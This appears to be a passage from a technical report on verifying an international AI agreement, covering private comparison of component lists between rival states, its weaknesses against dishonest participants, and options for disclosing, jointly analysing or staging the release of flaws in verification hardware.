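Suppose each list has three components. The two sides convert each name to a number with an agreed hash. Each side has a secret exponent, 3 for the Prover and 7 for the Verifier. To encrypt a number, a side raises it to its secret exponent and keeps the remainder after division by 101. The two sides can encrypt a number in either order and get the same result, because (x³)⁷ equals (x⁷)³.

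| Component | Owner | Hashed name | Encrypted by its owner | Encrypted by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library A | Prover | 2 | 8 | 89 |
| Network chip B | Prover | 5 | 24 | 16 |
| Compiler C | Prover | 7 | 40 | 83 |
| Library A | Verifier | 2 | 27 | 89 |
| Network chip D | Verifier | 3 | 66 | 50 |
| Compiler E | Verifier | 11 | 29 | 48 |

Each side encrypts and shuffles its own list, then sends it to the other, which encrypts and shuffles it again. When they compare the final lists, 89 appears on both, so they share one component. Because of the shuffling, neither side knows which one. A real system uses numbers hundreds of digits long, since anybody could work out exponents this small.

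Zhai and colleagues built this method into INDaaS, the system described earlier for auditing the structure of cloud services. Their private version gives a customer a score for each combination of cloud providers, equal to the number of components they all share divided by the number of different components across all their lists. The example scores 1/5, or 0.2. In a test on the software of four storage systems, pairs scored from 0.14 to 0.51. A customer who wanted two independent copies of some data would choose the pair with the lowest score.

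A low score can mislead a treaty designer. Two lists of 500 components with one in common would score only 0.001, but that component could be the cryptographic library on which every verdict depends. The number of shared components is therefore more useful than the score, though it does not show whether a device has an alternative to the shared part. For very long lists, Zhai suggests estimating the score from samples. The error is roughly 1/√m for m samples, or about 0.05 for 400 samples, which is far too large to reveal one shared library.

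If the count is not zero, the two sides can find the shared component by repeating the comparison with half of one list, then half of that, and so on. Ten repetitions are enough for 1,000 components. A dishonest side could submit a list with one real name and 499 invented ones, and the count would show whether the other side uses that component. It could also leave components off its list to appear more independent.

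Zhai assumes that participants follow the procedure and do not collude, which is reasonable for companies with reputations to protect but not for rival states. One proposed remedy is trusted hardware that confirms each participant ran the right program. This is a poor choice here because such hardware can be physically attacked, and participants can still give the right program a false list. The other proposed remedy is for participants to sign and keep the lists they used, so that an authorised auditor can check them later. That would deter lying, but the two states would have to trust the auditor with the lists.

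Matching software by name can miss shared components even when every party is honest. Zhai identifies software by its standard name and version, so the comparison has the same gaps as a merged bill of materials. Agreeing on names and running a second comparison that ignores versions would close some of these gaps, but not the one left by unlisted code.

### Choices for an AI agreement

The two sides could publish the full design of the shared equipment and keep only the keys secret. Johnston's team built seals on this principle. When the inspector closes a seal, it stores a secret number, which it erases if somebody opens the container. An intruder who knows how the seal works still has to guess the number. If the number is four bytes long, a guess has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of being right. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) examines when the slogan "there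 is no security through obscurity" holds. Secrecy is most useful against a first attack, before the attacker has learned how the defence works. A state can practise on replicas, as Cankaya points out, so hiding the design of a tap would achieve little.

Publishing a design also lets outsiders review it, and Baker and colleagues want open-source designs for the security hardware in AI chips. The main objection is that the Prover may find a flaw in the published design and not report it. Some things should stay secret even if the design is public. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* mentions keys, passwords and some surveillance. Under a treaty, the Verifier should also keep secret which records it plans to check.

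Separate national analyses would protect each side's methods. Each state would examine the whole design in private, then report an agreed minimum, such as how many single points of failure it found and which shared parts need replacing. Tolk also expects every party to make its own vulnerability assessment. However, nobody can tell whether a report is complete, and some problems appear only when analysts combine the two sides' information, such as both sides' computers containing the same software library.

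Baker and colleagues list red-teaming by companies, intelligence agencies or public contest among the work still to be done. If rival states formed a joint red team, its members would see the same attacks succeed, which would leave less room for argument about whether a flaw is real. They could also start on the repair at once. However, specialists from each state would learn the others' techniques, and each government could tell its own people to hold back their best attack. A joint team is therefore better at finding ordinary mistakes than at revealing what each state's intelligence service already knows.

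Each state could submit its full analysis to a neutral body, which would merge the two trees and report only the repairs needed. This is the only option that brings all the information together without giving it to the rival. But a spy on the staff could steal the whole merged analysis, as the history of international inspectorates suggests. The body could reduce this danger by recording which parts need attention but not how to attack them. It would also need experts in chips and cryptography, most of whom come from the states it is supposed to be neutral between.

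Staged release limits who knows about a flaw until after the repair. A small group from both sides learns the details first, then engineers fix the equipment, and then the wider group of reviewers learns what went wrong. This raises s, because the small group can prepare the repair before many people know why it is needed. It does not hide the flaw from the Prover, whose engineers have to approve the update and could compare it with the old version. If the repair will take months, the Verifier needs a temporary measure it can introduce first, such as extra guards at the affected sites or more frequent checks by another layer.

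For the example design, the best combination is probably open designs for the taps and sensors, private comparison for the processors in the trusted cluster, and staged release for any reported flaw. A state could still conceal a flaw it hoped to use. If three other teams were looking for it independently and each had a 30 per cent chance of finding it, there would be a 66 per cent chance that at least one succeeded.
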